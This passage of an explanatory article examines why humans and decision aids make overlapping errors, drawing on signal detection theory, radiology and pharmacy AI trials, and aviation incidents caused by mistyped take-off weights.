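| 1 | 2% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 makes joint errors nearly 16 times as common as they would be by chance. The increase is so large because errors are rare, so two unrelated errors would seldom coincide. With more than two possible answers, the user and the aid may give different wrong answers, so the formula gives an upper limit on false agreement.

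### Joint sensitivity

The overlap formula counts each judgment as right or wrong, while signal detection theory also models the strength of the evidence behind it. Its measure of sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence when there is a mistake and when there is none, divided by the random spread of the evidence. A judge with a *d*′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a *d*′ of 2 and no bias towards either answer is right 84% of the time.

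Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed that the performance of an ideal group of detectors depends on their number, their individual sensitivities and the correlation between their observations. Two equally good judges do best by averaging their evidence. Averaging leaves the distance between "mistake" and "no mistake" unchanged but shrinks the random spread to √[(1 + *r*)/2] of its former size. Therefore:

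joint *d*′ = *d*′ × √[2 / (1 + *r*)]

For two judges who each have a *d*′ of 2:

| Correlation of their evidence | Joint *d*′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 88% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the possible gain in accuracy is lost. The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the random parts of the two judges' evidence, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors. For the two judges in the table, an evidence correlation of 0.5 produces an error correlation of about 0.28. Researchers can't observe the evidence, but *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a way to estimate the evidence correlation from two observers' yes-or-no choices.

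### Why users and aids fail on the same cases

Some cases are hard for both users and aids. Kim and colleagues examined their pill checker's errors for the 2026 experiment and found that in 93% of them it had confused drugs of the same colour and shape. About half of the pills in their images were white and 60% were round. If the aid had confused pills at random, colour and shape would both have matched only about one time in seven.

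Those are also the pills a person would be expected to mix up, and the experiment offers some direct evidence of shared errors. In one block of trials, the pharmacists decided first, and the aid intervened only if it disagreed. They initially accepted 117 wrong fills, of which the aid had passed 22 (19%). They rejected 1,018 wrong fills, of which the aid had passed 68 (7%). The correlation between the pharmacists' and the aid's errors on wrong fills is therefore about 0.14. The aid passed 78% of right fills. Its approval would therefore divide the odds that a fill is wrong by about 10, based on its pass rate for all wrong fills, but by only about 4, based on its pass rate for those the pharmacists had missed.

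These figures require a correction to the published table, which assigns 798 trials to wrong fills that the aid misread and 90 to right fills that it misread. The two labels must have been swapped, because the 50 pharmacists each saw 16 misread right fills in the block, or 800 in all, and could have seen at most 250 misread wrong fills. The 90 trials with misread wrong fills probably came from only about six images, and one or two difficult images could account for much of the overlap in errors. There was no such overlap for right fills, where pharmacists made an initial error about 3.5% of the time whether or not the aid did.

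Overlap also arises when the user and the aid use the same source, because a misleading shadow on an X-ray, for example, can fool both. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues looked at the same chest X-rays as the AI. Among patients with the same expert diagnosis, radiologists gave higher probabilities of disease when the AI's prediction was higher, even if they had not seen that prediction.

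The amount of evidence that the user and the AI share varies by subject. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, define overlap as the proportion of the AI's evidence that the user already has. They estimated that overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, using data from an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot.

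The third source of overlap is an input that carries the user's error, like the mistyped aircraft weight in the take-off calculator.

### Do people discount advice that overlaps with their own view?

A user who knew about the overlap in errors could treat the aid's agreement as weaker evidence. People often fail to do this when they combine sources, a mistake known as correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) cite experiments that found correlation neglect in both financial decisions and simpler judgment tasks.

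The most detailed test with professionals is the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists assessed past cases with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, and they moved their estimates towards its predictions, yet on average their diagnoses did not improve. Accuracy meant agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. By this measure, an ideal combination of the radiologists' assessments and the AI's predictions would have scored 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

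To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist's belief changes:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the AI evidence that their own reading did not already cover. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, and radiologists treated all of the AI's evidence as new. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

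Someone who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so the advice can't make their decisions worse, but someone who ignores overlap can move in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% chance of it. Taken alone, that is a reason for concern. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow, and who knows that the AI usually gives patients with such shadows a 60% chance, should find 30% reassuring. If she treats the prediction as independent of what she saw, she becomes more worried instead of less.

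Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data. In cases where their model implied that radiologists would move in the wrong direction, AI assistance increased the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the expert diagnosis by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In cases where the model implied that they would move in the right direction without going too far, AI assistance reduced the gap by 0.095. Underweighting the AI cannot explain the increase. However, the researchers had not registered this model before the experiment, and they sorted the cases using their own estimates of how the evidence overlaps.

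Other data also show that people underweight AI advice, but are less clear about whether they neglect overlap. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants gave AI recommendations too little weight. In the chatbot data, Kong and colleagues estimated that workers gave the AI's evidence about 28% of the weight it deserved. They could rule out complete neglect of overlap, but there was too little overlap to tell how well workers allowed for it.

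Giving an aid too little weight can protect a user who ignores overlap, because it limits the double-counting of shared evidence. In the model by Kong and colleagues, such a user can be worse off with an aid than without one only if overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight given to the aid as a share of the proper weight. This threshold is 50% at full weight but 86% at the weight they estimated, which is far above any subject's overlap. Training users to trust an aid more could therefore do harm if the aid mostly repeats what they already know.

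### How far users fall short of the best combination

Users make poor use of a second opinion even when it is fully independent. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants to decide whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The instructions described the aid as a chemical test, and its errors were unrelated to how the image looked. The average hit and false alarm rates in the first of three experiments give approximately these results:

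| | *d*′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Participant with the aid | 2.6 | 90% |
| Aid alone | 3.0 | 93% |
| Best combination | 3.6 | 96% |

Participants fell about one unit of *d*′ short of the best combination in all three experiments. They would have done better by copying the aid, although in the third experiment the difference was slightly too small to be statistically credible. Neither a rating of the strength of the aid's evidence nor points for correct answers made a difference.

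Participants' sensitivity was close to that of someone who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, a rate equal to the aid's reliability. But their answers leaned towards the aid's less than they would have under this strategy, so Bartlett and McCarley could not establish that participants were using the strategy.

Overlap would have lowered the best possible result as well. For judges of unequal ability, the formula for joint sensitivity becomes:

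joint *d*′ = √[(*d*′h² + *d*′a² − 2*r* × *d*′h × *d*′a) / (1 − *r*²)]

If the user has a sensitivity of 2 and the aid has a sensitivity of 3, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the best joint *d*′ from 3.6 to 3.06, barely above the aid alone. At a correlation of two-thirds, the user's judgment adds nothing to the aid's.

Face matching shows a similar shortfall. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Most improved with a simulated aid that was 95% accurate, but on average they were still less accurate than the aid alone. In earlier experiments, participants had overruled correct advice and failed to notice the aid's mistakes. A few people reached 100% with the aid, so they must have corrected all its errors.

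Knowing when to trust an aid may not improve decisions if the user knows nothing the aid doesn't. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from a table of eight facts whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The AI used either all eight facts or seven of them. Participants adjusted their trust sensibly when they saw how confident the AI was, but this did not make the joint predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy may improve only if people have knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

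### Measuring the user's own contribution

Douer and Meyer propose a measure of how much of a decision comes from the user. It uses entropy, *H*, which is a measure of unpredictability. If *X* is the user's decision and *Y* is the aid's signal, then:

user's share = *H*(*X* given *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The share is 0 if the signal fully determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated. The pharmacist in the first section's example refilled 30 of 40 flagged bottles and dispensed 171 of 180 approved ones. Her decisions have an entropy of 0.67 bits overall and 0.38 bits once the signal is known, so her share is 57%.

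Overlap lowers the share even for a user who never looks at the aid, because someone who reaches the same answers from the same evidence is as predictable as someone who copies the aid. The share is therefore a good measure of what a human check adds, but not of the user's effort. It doesn't measure the quality of the user's decisions either, since a pharmacist who overruled the aid at random would score highly.

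In two laboratory experiments, participants' actual contributions closely matched those Douer and Meyer had calculated for an ideal user. The exceptions were participants who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They intervened more than they should have, as many of the face matchers did. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop does not ensure that the person contributes meaningfully.

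### What if the aid is much more accurate than the user?

A more accurate aid can be the worse safety check if its errors overlap with the user's, even when the user settles every disagreement correctly. Suppose a pharmacist errs on 2% of bottles and an aid on 0.2%. The two can't both be wrong more often than the aid is wrong, so the aid contradicts at least 90% of her errors, even if all of its own coincide with hers. But an aid with a 2% error rate would contradict 98% of them if its errors were independent of hers.

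Kong and colleagues model users who ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the aid's. For example, a user who is right 84% of the time alone might give the aid full weight even though she already knows 90% of its evidence. The aid's advice would make her less accurate only if the aid alone were right less than about 81% of the time, and then by no more than about one percentage point. In this model, an aid that is at least as accurate as its user never makes her less accurate.

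But the user and aid do better together than either does alone only within a narrow range. With 90% overlap, the aid alone beats the pair once its accuracy exceeds about 85%. With 50% overlap, the threshold is about 90%. In the chatbot study, workers using GPT-4o answered 85.1% of questions correctly, while the model alone answered 88.4% correctly, although help from the study's two chatbots raised workers' overall accuracy from 61% to 82%.

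Amin and colleagues distinguish an aid's value on its own from its marginal value, which is how much it could improve decisions beyond what the user's information already allows. A highly accurate aid that repeats the user's evidence has little marginal value to someone who already uses that evidence well. Such an aid is more useful to a tired pharmacist who looked at the right imprint and misread it.

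Making an aid more accurate does not prevent errors caused by wrong input. A take-off calculator might be right every time it is tested with correct weights. If pilots enter a wrong but plausible weight once in 500 flights, its results will still be wrong at least that often, each time because of a mistake the pilot has already made.

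## How pharmacists used an aid that checked filled prescriptions

The pill checker in the earlier examples is a prototype that a University of Michigan group built and tested with 30 licensed pharmacists between January and May 2023. Lester and colleagues reported accuracy and speed. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reported trust, and *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported eye movements. The trial and ethics numbers in the registry entry *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice with Interpretable Machine Intelligence* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) show that all three papers come from the same experiment, so they do not independently confirm one another.

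### From photograph to recommendation

The aid is an image classifier, a neural network trained on about 433,000 photographs of filled bottles to recognise the product in each. Different products can contain the same drug but differ in strength or manufacturer, and the visible differences can be tiny. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, which tested an earlier version, gives the example of one company's paroxetine tablets. The 30 mg and 40 mg tablets are both round and blue, but the 30 mg tablet is stamped N3 and the 40 mg tablet N4.

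The network makes 50 predictions for each photograph, randomly switching off some of its internal connections each time, so the predictions vary. Every prediction gives a probability for each product the network can identify, and the aid names the product with the highest average probability.

The aid shows users its result as four checkboxes, for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score. Four green ticks mean "accept", and any red cross means "reject". Some users also see a histogram of the 50 probabilities for the product the aid named. A green peak means the predictions were consistently confident, and a flat, multicoloured spread means they were not.

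Both displays came from focus groups with eight pharmacists, described in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023). The pharmacists said that they worked through a mental checklist of pill features, and they wanted to see which features the aid had checked and its level of confidence. The prototype also included a picture of the second most likely pill and a yellow "unsure" signal, but the trial tested only the checkboxes and the histogram.

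All four ticks depend on a single identification, although they look like separate checks. The aid identifies a product, looks up its features in a database and compares them with those of the prescribed product. If it mistakes Z for the prescribed product, X, all four boxes turn green, including the one for the imprint, even if the photograph clearly shows Z's imprint.

The histogram is also easy to misread, because a green peak means that the aid has identified the pills with high confidence, whether or not they match the prescription. If the aid identifies the pills as Z with high confidence and the prescription is for X, a green peak appears beside red crosses. The group's papers also differ in how they describe the histogram. Kim and colleagues say it shows the probability of the named product, whereas Tsai and colleagues say it shows the likelihood that the named product matches the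 prescribed one.

### Two hundred bottles each

Each pharmacist checked 200 bottles on a home or office computer, 100 with the aid and 100 without, in random order. The screen showed a reference image of the prescribed medicine next to a photograph of the filled bottle, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the fill. When the aid was on, its advice appeared with the images. Fifteen pharmacists saw only the checkboxes, and 15 saw the checkboxes and the histogram. After each aided decision, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right and then rated their trust in the aid.

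The researchers lowered the aid's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% by using a larger share of the photographs it had misread. Its advice was still right for 82 of the 100 bottles, because in three cases it misread the photograph but correctly warned that the fill was wrong. The researchers created the wrong fills by pairing a photograph with another product's reference image, so these were not real mistakes by pharmacy staff.

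The table gives the share of correct decisions and, for aided trials, the average decision time.

| Fill and advice | Bottles | No aid | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fill, aid warned | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% (6.3 s) | 96.1% (5.4 s) |
| Wrong fill, aid approved | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% (7.7 s) | 83.3% (5.8 s) |
| Right fill, aid approved | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% (5.1 s) | 94.1% (4.8 s) |
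| Right fill, aid warned | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% (9.3 s) | 86.2% (7.6 s) |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The unaided column has one figure for all wrong fills and one for all right fills. Lester and colleagues list the four pairs of times without labels, so their placement in the table is based on the assumption that they follow the order of the paper's charts.

Correct warnings helped most, raising the share of incorrect fills that pharmacists rejected by 11 to 15 percentage points. False alarms did the most harm, because they led pharmacists to reject many correct fills that they would probably have accepted on their own. The unaided trials used different photographs, so the false alarms might have involved bottles that were harder to judge. The 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues makes that explanation less likely, since pharmacists who had not yet seen any advice were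 just as accurate on the correct fills that the aid misread as on the others.

The histogram group did better than the checkbox group in three of the four rows, but worse overall. They rejected about 53 of the 900 correct fills that the aid had approved, while the checkbox group rejected about 7. In a pharmacy, nearly all prescriptions are correct fills that the aid approves. Lester and colleagues cite an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week for a community pharmacy. At the trial's rates, its pharmacists would reject about 70 correct fills a week with the histogram and about 10 with the checkboxes alone.

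The histogram group was also faster in every row, but the display may not be the reason. Each group had only 15 people, so chance differences can be large, and the histogram group was younger (36 on average, against 43). Comparing the two groups' unaided blocks could have shown whether they differed from the start, but the paper gives only one unaided figure for all 30 pharmacists.

### Compliance and reliance

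The published percentages are precise enough to calculate the number of decisions they represent. In each group, the 15 pharmacists received 570 warnings and 930 approvals in total.

| | Checkboxes | Checkboxes and histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fills rejected after a warning | 303 | 317 |
| Right fills rejected after a warning | 45 | 33 |
| Compliance | 348/570 (61%) | 350/570 (61%) |
| Right fills accepted after approval | 893 | 847 |
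| Wrong fills accepted after approval | 7 | 5 |
| Reliance | 900/930 (97%) | 852/930 (92%) |

Pharmacists complied with warnings at the same rate with either display, but those shown the histogram followed more of the correct warnings and fewer of the false ones. A pharmacist who judged every warning correctly would have complied with 58% of them, because 22 of every 38 were correct.

The checkbox group had a reliance of 97%, the same as a perfect pharmacist would have had, but only because its errors cancelled out. The group accepted 7 bad bottles and rejected 7 good ones.

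These ratios also include agreement that would have happened without the aid. At the unaided accuracy rates, pharmacists who never saw the advice would have agreed with about 49% of the warnings and 92% of the approvals. The histogram group accepted 92% of the bottles the aid approved, so the approvals seem to have made no difference to its decisions.

Wiczorek and Meyer's baseline method, which gives a score of zero to someone who ignores the advice, leads to the same conclusion. Measured against the unaided results for all 30 pharmacists, compliance was 0.61 with the checkboxes and 0.70 with the histogram. Reliance was 0.48 with the checkboxes but −0.06 with the histogram. Both groups therefore became more willing to reject a bottle after a warning, but only the checkbox group became more willing to accept one after an approval.

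### Did the histogram protect against wrong approvals?

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram "acted as a safeguard" against advice to approve a wrong fill. Pharmacists rejected 83.3% of these fills with the histogram and 76.7% without it. But the aid wrongly approved only two bottles per pharmacist, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30 in each group.

The two groups accepted 12 wrong fills in total, and the difference of two between them is no evidence of protection. If chance alone divided the 12 between the groups, a difference of two or more would occur about three times in four. All 60 decisions also concerned the same two wrong fills, so even a large difference might not have applied to other pills.

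The results also do not establish that wrong approvals did any harm. Without the aid, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrong fills, or about 24 in 30, which is between the rates for the two groups. Wrong approvals may well mislead pharmacists, but this trial had too few of them to tell.

Kim and colleagues report that the histogram showed high certainty for both of these errors, so it could hardly have alerted anyone to them. Lester and colleagues suggest that it worked indirectly, by reminding pharmacists that the aid could be wrong, which made them more cautious. They write that the histogram group was more likely than the checkbox group to reject fills, right or wrong, whatever the aid advised. The results for false alarms contradict this, because the histogram group rejected 33 of those 240 right fills and the checkbox group rejected 45.

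The evidence that the histogram helped with warnings is stronger. The histogram group rejected 14 more of the 330 wrong fills that the aid flagged, and 12 fewer of the 240 correct fills that it flagged. One pharmacist reported slowing down whenever the plot turned red and yellow, which may be how it helped. But these differences are modest for two groups of 15, and a few unusually careful pharmacists could have produced them.

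The researchers changed their interpretation before publication. Their submitted manuscript, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2024), *Effect of uncertainty-aware artificial intelligence models on human reaction time and decision-making*, called the histogram a safeguard, as the published paper does, but warned that its advice "may be confusing or misleading to pharmacists". The published paper omits this warning and attributes the extra rejections to caution. Either explanation could account for why the histogram group rejected 53 good bottles that the aid had approved. The histogram showed a solid green bar for every one of those bottles, so the pharmacists were not responding to visible uncertainty about them.

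### Trust

Kim and colleagues found that pharmacists with the histogram trusted the aid more at the end of the session (*t* = 1.854, 28 degrees of freedom, *P* = 0.04). This *P* value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, gives a *P* value of 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

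The published paper says that the researchers expected the histogram to raise trust, which would justify a one-tailed test. The manuscript submitted in May 2024, *Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), reports the same result (*P* = 0.037) but mentions neither that expectation nor a one-tailed test. The trade magazine Drug Topics (2026) reported that uncertainty displays significantly enhance pharmacists' trust, but did not mention how close the result was to the significance threshold.

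Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that was not significant even in a one-tailed test. The histogram group also seems to have been slightly more inclined to trust machines before the trial began, by about 0.31 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the 0.38 difference in average trust in the aid.

The final rating may summarize the session poorly. Trust changed more from bottle to bottle in the histogram group, and every pharmacist saw the aided bottles in the same order. If the last few were correct approvals, the group whose trust rose more after correct approvals would finish with a higher rating.

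The trust adjustments differed as follows:

| The aid's advice | Effect of the histogram on trust |
|---|---|
| Approved a right fill | Larger rise |
| Approved a wrong fill | Larger fall |
| Rejected a wrong fill | A fall instead of a rise |
| Rejected a right fill | No significant difference |

The larger fall after wrong approvals makes sense, because the histogram had shown the wrong identifications as nearly certain. When the histogram shows uncertainty, the user at least has a reason to check, but after an error shown as nearly certain, the user has reason to doubt both the identification and the histogram.

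The evidence for this larger fall is weaker than its *P* value (< 0.001) suggests. The fall was calculated from at most 60 rating changes, two for each pharmacist, yet the test had about 2,940 degrees of freedom, close to the total number of rating changes in the trial. The statistical model accounts for differences between pharmacists in their average rating change, but not in how strongly they react to a wrong approval. A few pharmacists with extreme reactions could therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

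The aid's correct warnings lowered the histogram group's trust in it, although the group acted on 96% of them. The histogram showed a wide spread for 16 of the 22 bottles, and one pharmacist reported being "even less trusting" when the colours were mixed. The pharmacists trusted the aid less because it showed uncertainty, even though its advice was right. A designer who judged the display by trust ratings alone might remove it from the cases where it seems to have helped most.

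### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track the pharmacists' eyes. Pharmacists working alone usually looked first at the reference image and last at the filled bottle. Those using either of the aid's displays looked first at the checkboxes in about 42% of trials. The histogram group looked last at the histogram in 51% of trials and at the filled bottle in only 24%.

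The pharmacists gave the aid some of their attention but still inspected the pills. They looked at the filled bottle 4.4 times on average without the aid, 4.3 times with the checkboxes and 5.1 times with the histogram. The median time spent looking at it was 0.80 seconds both without the aid and with the checkboxes, and 0.92 seconds with the histogram. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the shorter looks in the checkbox group may reflect overreliance, but pharmacists who had no aid to rely on looked just as briefly.

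The histogram group inspected for longer but decided faster, and these results are hard to reconcile. The eye-tracking figures are medians, but the decision times appear to be averages, which a few very slow decisions in the checkbox group could have raised. The eye-tracking analysis also excluded some trials as unreliable, including 18% of the unaided ones.

When the advice was wrong, pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 when it was right. Of the 18 pieces of wrong advice, 16 were false alarms, so the result mainly shows that pharmacists look again when the aid rejects a bottle that seems right to them. Tsai and colleagues take the result as a sign of automation bias, but a better test would be whether pharmacists look for less time when the aid approves a wrong bottle, and the trial had only two such bottles.

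### From frequent errors to rare ones

In the trial, about one bottle in four was filled wrongly. In real pharmacies, wrong fills are much rarer, and so are the aid's mistakes at its normal accuracy. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,215 prescriptions a week, 1.5% of the bottles are wrong before anyone checks them, and the aid misreads 1.54% of all bottles. The aid would then give about 18 correct warnings and 18 false alarms a week. About half of its warnings would be right, close to the 58% in the trial. If only 0.25% of bottles were wrong, about one warning in seven would be right, and pharmacists might learn to dismiss them.

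Wrong approvals would be far rarer in the pharmacy than in the trial. Even if the aid named the prescribed drug every time it misread a wrongly filled bottle, the pharmacy would see about 15 wrong approvals a year at the higher error rate and two or three at the lower one. The number could be higher if staff tend to confuse the same pills as the aid. Pharmacists in the trial saw two wrong approvals in a hundred bottles and immediately learned of both. After weeks of correct approvals and no feedback, they might inspect approved bottles less carefully than they did in the trial. Zheng and colleagues report that pharmacists in the focus groups feared their colleagues would check less thoroughly once the aid had approved the pills.

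The histogram would also look different, because the earlier version of the classifier gave its chosen product a probability above 0.9 for 96% of photographs. A pharmacist would see a green peak almost every time. A rare spread of colours might then stand out more than it did in the trial, or pharmacists might have stopped looking at the histogram by the time one appeared. That version's probabilities also tended to be too low. When it gave a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, it was right 89% of the time, so a pharmacist who took such figures at face value would doubt it too often.

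Even the 98.5% may not hold at another pharmacy, because the photographs all came from one mail-order company. In the test of the earlier version, about 8% of the misread photographs had an unusual background, compared with 0.4% of a sample that it had read correctly. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a 2026 review, warns that the reported performance of such systems depends heavily on the dataset and imaging conditions. Errors can also be concentrated in particular drugs. The earlier version mistook the heart medicine amiodarone for the gout medicine allopurinol in 21 of 31 photographs, so pharmacists would have received false alarms most of the times they dispensed amiodarone.

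Checking photographs is a realistic task for some pharmacists. In 2021, 24 US states allowed pharmacists to approve prescriptions remotely from pictures. But most still check the physical bottle, and those in the focus groups wanted to handle the pills. Handling them might help pharmacists resolve a disputed warning.

The trial also differs from the students' rotation task in who made the mistake. The students had already chosen a picture themselves when the aid confirmed it, and they then recognised only 24% of their errors. The pharmacists were checking bottles that a robot had filled, and they rejected 48 of the 60 wrong fills that the aid approved. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the students' figure covers only cases they had already got wrong, while the pharmacists' figure includes wrong fills they would have noticed anyway.

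In many pharmacies a technician fills the bottle and the pharmacist inspects it, much as in the trial. But Tsai and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of community pharmacists worked alone. A pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong tablets and then checks it herself may misread the imprint the same way twice. Neither this trial nor the 2026 experiment tested what she does when the aid approves that bottle.

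## When the aid works from what people enter or record

When a pilot types a wrong but plausible weight into a take-off calculator, it shows the results in the usual format without a warning. The calculator hasn't checked whether the weight is correct, so the lack of a warning is not a reason to rely on the results.

### A mistyped weight on Emirates flight 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board prepared to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) describes what followed almost second by second.

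The aircraft's flight management system showed a take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and type 362.9 into a separate laptop that calculated the take-off settings. But he typed 262.9, most likely by hitting the 2 key instead of the 3 beside it. He ran the calculation and copied the results onto the flight plan in 26 seconds.

Investigators later entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops:

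| | 262.9 tonnes | 362.9 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision speed (last point to abandon take-off) | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Rotation speed (pilot raises the nose) | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Take-off safety speed | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Flex temperature | 74°C | 43°C |
| Green dot speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

The flex temperature is a fictitious air temperature that makes the engines deliver less than full thrust, which reduces wear. The green dot speed is the most efficient speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it is a convenient way to check for a wrong weight.

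None of the figures in the first column looks absurd. In the previous two months, the four pilots on board had flown several types of aircraft at take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes. All four had seen figures very similar to the wrong ones on this type of A340. The two operating pilots said such figures had become "just numbers". The first officer thought the flex temperature looked high, but other tasks distracted him and he expected a later check to catch any error.

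The airline's procedures included five checks that could have revealed the wrong weight:

1. The captain was supposed to check the laptop entries silently. He read out the runway details and continued in silence, but other activity in the cockpit distracted him.
2. The pilots were supposed to compare the laptop's weight aloud with the one in the flight management system. They skipped this step, probably because the first officer was about to read a clearance back to air traffic control.
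3. Each pilot was supposed to compare the two weights again, silently. The investigators could not establish whether either did. The check may have seemed redundant, since the final weights had arrived before the calculation.
4. The first officer was supposed to read out both weights. He read 361.9 from the flight management system, then "326.9" from the flight plan, and immediately corrected himself to 362.9. He assumed that he had miscopied the number and changed the 2 on the paper to a 3.
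5. The captain was supposed to compare the two green dot speeds, which had to agree to within 2 knots. The first officer read out 265 from the flight management system, and the laptop had given 225. The captain hesitated and said "yes".

The fourth check came closest to working. The first officer saw the discrepancy, but he corrected the copy and not the calculation. In the fifth check, both speeds began with a 2 and ended in a 5, and ATSB suggests that the captain looked mainly at the last digit, where he expected any difference to be. The first officer similarly concentrated on the right-hand digits of the weight, because most of the weight errors he had met came from small last-minute changes.

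The pilots did complete one other comparison, in which the captain read out the speeds he had entered into the flight management system and the first officer checked them against the flight plan. They all matched because both sets came from the same calculation. To the pilots, this was one more check that the figures had passed, but it could reveal only a mistake in copying the speeds, not a wrong weight.

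The correct weight was available in the cockpit throughout, so the crew could have used it to find the error. The captain told investigators that in his experience the laptop's figures were "always right". The figures were correct for the weight the first officer had typed, but that weight was wrong.

With the correct settings, the aircraft would have reached a rotation speed of 161 knots after 2,065 metres. Instead, it took 2,496 metres to reach 145 knots, which was too slow to lift off. The tail struck the runway, the captain ordered full thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end and hit a light and several antennas as it became airborne. All four pilots said the acceleration had felt normal for a heavy A340. *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport* (Ballard, 2021) reports that the crew noticed the wrong weight only while preparing to land back at Melbourne.

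### Two calculations from one spoken number

Airlines often have two pilots calculate the takeoff settings separately, so that one can catch the other's error. On 9 July 2024, the crew of a LATAM Boeing 777 carrying 398 people did so at Milan Malpensa and still took off with settings for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. Italy's air safety agency, ANSV, published its findings in *Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG, Milan Malpensa “Silvio Berlusconi” Airport* (2026).

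An instructor captain read the aircraft's total weight from a cockpit display and mentally subtracted the taxi fuel. The answer should have been 328.4 tonnes, but he said "228.8" aloud. He and the captain he was training both typed this number into their tablets, which gave identical results, including a rotation speed of 149 knots instead of 181. ANSV, Italy's air accident investigation agency, concluded that the pilots considered the results correct because the two sets matched.

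Suppose each pilot gets the weight badly wrong on one flight in 1,000. If they work independently, both will be wrong on about one flight in a million, and even then their results will match only if they make the same mistake. If one pilot supplies the number for both, both will be wrong on one flight in 1,000, and their results will always match. The spoken number raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 1.

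Unlike the Emirates crew, the LATAM pilots received a warning. The flight computer had the correct weight, and when they entered the tablet's settings, it could not find a valid take-off solution. It left its own reference speeds blank and displayed "V-SPEEDS UNAVAILABLE". None of the three pilots in the cockpit understood why. One suggested checking the switch that displays the speeds, but it was already on. The instructor said to proceed about half a minute after reading out the message.

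The airline's manual prohibited take-off with this message showing, but it described the cause as an unusual combination of thrust and weight, not a possible entry error. The failure also left the flight computer without a calculated minimum speed, so it could not block speeds that were too low, as it normally does. ANSV lists three earlier events, in 2013, 2015 and 2017, in which Boeing 777 crews missed or misunderstood the same message. At Malpensa, the tail scraped the runway for 723 metres before the aircraft lifted off. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely.

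LATAM has since banned pilots from asking each other for these figures. Each pilot must take them from the official document, such as the loadsheet, which lists the weights of the passengers, cargo and fuel.

That rule cannot help when the loadsheet itself is wrong. In December 2024, a data entry error in Qantas's departure system removed 51 passengers from the records of a Boeing 737 leaving Canberra. ATSB's *Loadsheet error not communicated prior to 737 take-off* (2025) describes how the crew received a weight that was 4,291 kg too low and so calculated take-off speeds 3 to 4 knots too slow. Two pilots who copied that weight independently would have entered the same wrong figure, and the error was too small for either of them to notice from experience.

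Most modern aircraft still offer little automatic protection against such errors. The United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Take-off Performance* (July 2026) that a calculation based on the wrong weight may be "accepted and flown by the automation as though it were correct". In *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed on-board monitoring for some large aircraft.

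Accident reports show how cross-checks fail but not how often, because investigators rarely see the cases in which a check worked. ANSV cites at least 31 serious incidents and accidents caused by wrong take-off settings between 1999 and 2015, three of them fatal. Both operating pilots on the Emirates flight said the same procedures had caught entry errors before. Those successes may have made them less careful, because each believed someone else would find any mistake.

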